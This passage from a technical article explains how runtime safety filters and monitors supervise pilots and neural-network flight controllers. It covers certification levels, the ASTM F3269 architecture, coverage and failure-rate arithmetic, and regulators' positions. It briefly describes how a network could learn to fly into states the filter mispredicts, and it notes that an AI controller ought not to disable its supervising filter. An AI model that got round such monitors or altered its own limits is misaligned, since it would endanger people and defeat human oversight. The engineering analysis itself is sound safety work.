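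Alerts should distinguish a filter's intervention from its failure. The Georgia Tech system showed its planned path around the ships but gave no signal when the filter could not find a safe command, which is the event a supervisor most needs to know about. A change of control also needs an unmistakable alert. If control changes several times per flight, as it did on the drone, engineers should find out why the monitor keeps tripping rather than make the alarm louder.

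Logs are necessary because pilots cannot always tell afterwards whether they or the filter was flying. Lyons reports that before his team's study, people knew little about Auto GCAS activations outside flight tests. The results helped engineers improve the system. A useful log would record the pilot's command, the filtered command, the active limit and the sensor readings throughout the flight. Recording only the interventions would miss cases where the filter should have acted but did not. Storage is not an obstacle, since 30 four-byte values recorded 50 times a second take up about 22 megabytes an hour.

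Permission to change a filter's limits should be more restricted than permission to switch the filter off, because the filter will enforce a floor even if someone has set it 1,000 feet too low. Pilots could choose between tested settings in flight, as they already do with the Auto GCAS buffers, while any new limit would need a second person's approval. An AI controller should not be able to change the limits or turn off the filter that supervises it.

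Whether a pilot may switch the filter off depends on the filter's faults and purpose, but the rule should not vary with local habit, as it did among F-16 units in the first year. Formation flying may be a good reason to turn off ground collision avoidance at high altitude. The display should then keep showing that the protection is off, and the system should remind the pilot to turn it back on before descending.

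## Certifying a filter, and certifying AI behind a filter

To certify a filter, a manufacturer has to show the regulator that each dangerous failure is rare enough given the severity of its consequences, and that its engineers developed the software with enough rigour. A mathematical proof and a few successful flights are not enough. Neural networks are hard to certify under these rules, so many engineers hope to certify the filter and leave the network behind it largely untrusted.

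### From severity to assurance level

Engineers list the ways each aircraft function could fail and classify each failure by its effects. The class sets a maximum probability for the failure and a *design assurance level*, which determines how rigorously they must develop the function. The table shows the usual scale for airliners. The last column gives the number of objectives at each level in DO-178C, the industry's standard for airborne software.

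| Class of failure | Typical effect | Maximum probability per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in a billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | Some injuries, or much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly more work, or discomfort | Can be higher | D | 26 |

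The one-in-a-billion target comes from a rough calculation. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed one accident per ten million hours for all system failures together. They assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this allowance equally among them.

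Small aircraft have looser targets. For a light aeroplane with one piston engine, FAA guidance accepts a catastrophic failure once in a million hours and level C software.

A filter that fails to act does no harm until the primary controller makes a dangerous mistake, but one that acts when it should not could destroy the aircraft at once, for example by pushing the nose down near the ground. Even an optional filter may therefore need design assurance level A if it has full authority over the controls. Designers can reduce the required level by limiting that authority, but the filter may then be too weak to prevent a crash.

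### What counts as evidence for software

Engineers can measure how often a hardware part wears out, but software doesn't wear out. A programming mistake gives the same wrong answer whenever the same conditions recur. DO-178C therefore sets objectives for the development work instead of attaching failure rates to its levels.

Developers break the system's requirements into detailed ones, write code to meet them, and trace each piece of code back to a requirement. They test every requirement, then measure how much of the code the tests ran. Untested code points to a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for.

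Suppose a filter starts a recovery if the margin is negative and the data are valid and the aircraft is not landing. At level C, one test that triggers the recovery is enough, because it executes the instruction that starts it. Level B also needs a test in which the recovery does not start. If a programmer typed "or" instead of the first "and", these two tests could miss the mistake, for example if the second had a positive margin and invalid data. Level A requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes four tests here and would expose the mistake.

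Developers also have to establish the longest time the code can take to run. This is straightforward for a blending filter, which performs a fixed number of operations. A filter that solves an optimisation problem iteratively needs a cap on the number of iterations and a safe command to send if it reaches the cap.

### Why learned controllers fit badly

*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, identifies traceability as the main problem in certifying neural networks. Humans design conventional software for other humans to read, and its source code can be traced to requirements. A network's detailed design comes from training, and nobody can trace its individual parts to what the aircraft needs.

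The usual coverage measures also provide little information. A simple network's code may be a short loop that multiplies and adds, so one test can execute every line whether the network flies perfectly or crashes the aircraft. How it flies depends on the weights, perhaps 100,000 numbers that have no meaning individually.

Writing the requirements can be just as hard. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) gives perception in poor visibility as an example of a task that conventional engineering cannot readily solve. An engineer can require a network to find the runway in fog, but cannot break that requirement down into a rule for every pattern of pixels. The gap analysis in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* starts from the position that existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI.

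Randomness is a smaller obstacle. A network whose weights stay fixed after training can be programmed to give the same output every time it receives the same input. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, its AI working group's page, describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic, which is misleading for such a network. Even with a fixed network, though, engineers cannot easily infer from a test what it will do with a slightly different input.

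### ASTM F3269

ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers a way around this problem. The standard, intended mainly for uncrewed aircraft, calls the primary controller the *complex function* and the backup controller the *recovery function*, and specifies the parts around them.

| Part | Task | Some of its requirements |
|---|---|---|
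| Input manager | Checks incoming data | Tests all data for consistency, and reports their accuracy and delay |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the aircraft will leave its safe state | Selects exactly one source of commands at a time |
| Switch | Connects that source to the aircraft | Obeys only the monitor |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft safe | Uses only assured data, and has a command ready when the monitor selects it |
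| Complex function | Flies the aircraft the rest of the time | No numbered requirements of its own |

The first four parts must be *assured*, meaning the designer has enough evidence of their rigour. A safety assessment sets the required level of assurance. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that these parts need the same level as the function they constrain. If the aircraft is flown by a neural network whose failure would be catastrophic, the filter needs level A.

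Not all sensors and data links have to meet that level, because the input manager can check data from unassured sources before the other parts use it. A range check would reject a compass heading of 400 degrees but not one frozen at 90 degrees, so the input manager also has to compare measurements with a model of how the aircraft behaves. For example, the heading should change when the aircraft is banking and turning.

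The standard fits switching filters better than blending ones, because its switch must output only the command of the selected function, whereas Guardrails sends a mixture. A designer could treat the whole blend as the recovery function and pass the pilot's command through the input manager, but the recovery function would then be in control for the entire flight, since Guardrails alters every command at least slightly. The standard's architecture is meant to be tailored, but a regulator would have to agree to such a large change.

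Its examples show how widely the idea applies. In one, the pilot, though licensed, is the unassured function, and automatic ground collision avoidance is the filter. In another, contributed by an FAA software specialist, an autopilot keeps learning in flight. A recovery function takes over if the autopilot commands something unsafe, and the pilot is the second backup.

The German Aerospace Center's example is a small uncrewed cargo aircraft that flies over empty land. If it crosses its boundary, the filter ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area. Sacrificing the aircraft is an acceptable recovery here because the aim is to protect people on the ground.

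GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, shows only the 2017 and 2021 editions, and ASTM still listed the 2021 edition as active in March 2026. FAA staff helped write it, but the agency does not appear to have formally accepted it as a way to meet its rules.

### Justifying the boundary

The designer first sets *predefined bounds*, the limits that the aircraft must never cross. The *trigger threshold*, where the monitor hands control to the recovery function, lies inside these bounds. The gap between the two has to allow for everything that happens from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery. In the earlier 20-degree dive, taking half a second to detect the problem and switch raises the threshold for a 3 g pull-up from 121 m to 155 m above the floor.

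The designer must also show where the filter works, which the standard calls its *coverage*. Let *R*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub> and so on be the sets of conditions in which each recovery function is proven to work, and *M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub> and so on the corresponding sets for the monitors. Then

coverage = (*R*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *R*<sub>2</sub> ∪ …) ∩ (*M*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *M*<sub>2</sub> ∪ …).

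Suppose one recovery works from 200 to 400 knots and another from 250 to 450, while the monitor works from 220 to 500. Together they cover 220 to 450 knots. If the network needs to fly at 480 knots, the designer has to develop a recovery for that speed or forbid flight at that speed.

The formula can count a point as covered because a monitor and a recovery both exist there, even if they do not match. For example, at some speed the only monitor might detect an approaching airspace boundary, while the only recovery might be a wings-level pull-up, which will not turn the aircraft away. Nagarajan and colleagues state the condition more carefully, requiring that the monitor be able to trigger a *suitable* recovery.

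Coverage resembles the *operational design domain*, which *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) describes as the conditions under which the learned part of a system must work as expected. The two can differ. A network may work well outside the filter's coverage, where the filter does not protect the aircraft, or work badly inside it, so that the filter has to intervene often.

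### What the network still has to show

ASTM's standard recommends that designers not use a filter to excuse a poor primary controller, but it sets no minimum reliability or test score. ASTM also recommends keeping false alarms to an acceptable rate and tells designers to prevent frequent switching, but lets them set the figures.

The older guidelines for aircraft systems, ARP4754A, are stricter. When a catastrophe requires two separate development errors, such as one in the network and one in an independent filter, developers can build one part to level A and the other to at least level C, or build both to level B. A level A filter therefore reduces the evidence needed for the network but does not remove it.

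The ASTM standard sets no such minimum. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to conventional assurance, one that should make it possible to certify functions with no conventional evidence at all. A manufacturer that wanted to use this approach for a passenger aircraft would have to persuade the regulator to accept less assurance than ARP4754A calls for.

However, Nagarajan and colleagues note that designers can claim partial credit for any assurance work they have already done on the network.

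### Does the burden of proof move to the filter?

Hobbs and colleagues describe run-time assurance as a near-term path to certification for autonomous controllers. It is tempting to conclude that the filter takes over the burden of proof. Some simple arithmetic shows how far that is true. Let *r* be the number of unsafe demands that the AI makes per flight hour, and *p* the probability that the filter fails to stop one. If the two kinds of failure are independent, then

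accidents per flight hour = *r* × *p*.

If the target is one in a billion and the AI makes one unsafe demand per 1,000 hours, *p* can be at most one in a million. The table gives other cases, and its last column shows how many trials without a failure would support each limit on *p* at 95% confidence.

| Unsafe demands by the AI | Highest permitted failure rate of the filter | Failure-free trials needed |
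|---|---|---|
| One per 100,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 demands | 30,000 |
| One per 1,000 hours | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| One per hour | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A better AI therefore makes the filter's task much easier, but someone has to prove that the AI is that good. Showing that it makes fewer than one unsafe demand per 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours of representative operation with no unsafe demands, or about 4,700 hours if one occurs. Unlike three billion hours, either total is feasible in simulation and conceivable in flight.

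Retraining the network can change *r*, so hours logged before retraining may no longer count as evidence. ASTM lists rapid upgrades after certification as a benefit of filters, but that benefit is secure only if the filter meets the target without relying on the network's past behaviour. The designer then has to assume that the network could issue an unsafe command at any moment, and rely on the filter alone to meet the target.

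The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the network and the filter fail independently. Suppose one unsafe demand in 10,000 comes from a false sensor reading that also causes the filter to let the demand through. With one unsafe demand per 1,000 hours, this alone causes one accident every ten million hours, 100 times the target rate, even if the filter stops every other unsafe demand. The network and filter can also share an error when they use different sensors. If the training simulator and the filter's model rely on the same incorrect wind-tunnel data, the network may learn to fly into states where the filter's predictions are wrong.

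The formula leaves out accidents that the filter causes by intervening falsely, which need a separate target.

### Proof, simulation and flight testing

If a filter succeeds in all of *n* independent, like trials, its failure rate is below

1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

with 95% confidence, or about 3/*n* when *n* is large. For 14 trials, the bound is 19%. Even if the 14 successes on the X-62A had met these conditions, they would be compatible with a filter that fails almost one time in five.

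Flight tests cannot close the gap between 19% and one in a million. The Auto GCAS test team managed about 16 recoveries per flight, and at that rate three million recoveries would take about 185,000 flights. In simulation, 1,000 processors running at real-time speed could finish three million one-minute encounters, or 50,000 hours, in about two days. But these simulations would only show that the filter protects the simulated aircraft from the encounters the engineers thought to generate.

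The main argument therefore has to come from proof. A proof covers every state in the safe set and every command the network might send, so it does not depend on how often dangerous commands occur. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use such formal methods in place of some reviews and tests. The proof depends on assumptions, such as a maximum delay, a minimum available load factor and a maximum prediction error. Each assumption becomes a requirement for which engineers need evidence. They also have to show that the software computes what the proof describes.

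Simulation is better for finding mistakes in those assumptions. Engineers can search for failures by simulating frozen sensors, severe gusts or damaged control surfaces, and trace each failure to its cause. They can also run the network with the filter for thousands of hours to estimate how often the network outputs unsafe commands and how often the filter intervenes unnecessarily.

Flight tests show whether the model describes the real aircraft. If the team measures the prediction error in 59 independent manoeuvres, typical of those the aircraft will fly, it can be 95% confident that the largest error is at least as big as the errors in 95% of future manoeuvres. Up to one manoeuvre in 20 could still have a larger error, so the largest measured error cannot serve as the strict maximum that a proof assumes. The team also needs physical reasons why the error cannot grow much further, plus a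 safety margin. More flights help most when they test new conditions, such as a heavier aircraft or stronger winds.

None of this covers random hardware faults. Even a filter with a perfect proof could run on a computer that fails once in 100,000 hours. Engineers address these faults with measured failure rates, duplicate computers and an analysis of how faults combine.

### Regulators at the end of 2026

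The FAA already gives substantial credit to one kind of filter, the automatic flight limits on fly-by-wire airliners such as the Airbus A350. Under *special conditions*, which the agency writes for aircraft features that existing rules do not cover, the manufacturer can demonstrate that the limits prevent a stall, in place of some of the usual stall tests. The limits must take effect smoothly and leave the pilot enough room to manoeuvre. Several limits acting together must not interfere dangerously with one another, and a failed sensor must not restrict the aircraft so much that the pilot cannot fly it safely.

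This credit applies to conventional, highly assured software with a trained pilot in command, so it does not establish that a filter could compensate for an unproven neural network. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes *learned* AI, which is fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. It favours starting with low-risk uses and building up experience. The roadmap is a work plan and does not set a fixed reduction in the evidence required for an AI with a runtime monitor.

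EASA is further along with general rules for AI. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover AI that assists people or works with them under supervision. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the proposal includes supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation.

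The latest draft of EASA's concept paper on AI, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, does include reinforcement learning. It also covers *advanced automation*, in which the human may be remote or absent. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary, the draft proposes that an independent "operational oversight system" could take over the role of a watchful human. A safety filter could form part of such a system. The same summary describes a possible one-level reduction in assurance for AI that makes operations safer overall. Because the reduction is based on the AI's net benefit, adding a filter would not automatically qualify a system for it.

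In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also expects *operational monitoring*, which means detecting declining performance, unexpected behaviour or changes in the data after an AI enters service. Monitoring could show over several months that a network is making more unsafe control demands, but it cannot replace a filter, which has to stop each unsafe demand immediately.

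SAE International and EUROCAE had hoped to publish their joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, in June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed afterwards, and it cannot be used above level C.

The level C maximum matches the minimum in ARP4754A. On paper, a manufacturer could therefore put a level C network behind an independent level A filter, even where failure of both would be catastrophic. This would not help the many flight controllers trained by reinforcement learning, because SAE International and EUROCAE have left that method to a second edition. EUROCAE does not expect its report on the gaps until June 2027. The presentation of the draft also mentions no separate credit for runtime monitoring,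 so any credit would have to come from the system's architecture under the existing guidelines.

Military services approve their own aircraft and can accept risks that a civil regulator would not. They can limit an experimental AI to a test range, require a safety pilot and have a senior official accept the remaining risk in writing. Such approvals allow aircraft like the X-62A to fly with software that changes overnight, but they do not cover routine flights without those precautions.

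The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, gives explicit but limited credit for independent safeguards. Software falls in the most demanding control category if nothing else could intervene in time to prevent an accident, and moves down one category if an independent safety mechanism, such as a filter, has time to act. For a catastrophic hazard, both categories require the highest level of rigour, so a filter doesn't reduce the rigour required. For a hazard one step less severe, a filter reduces it by one level.
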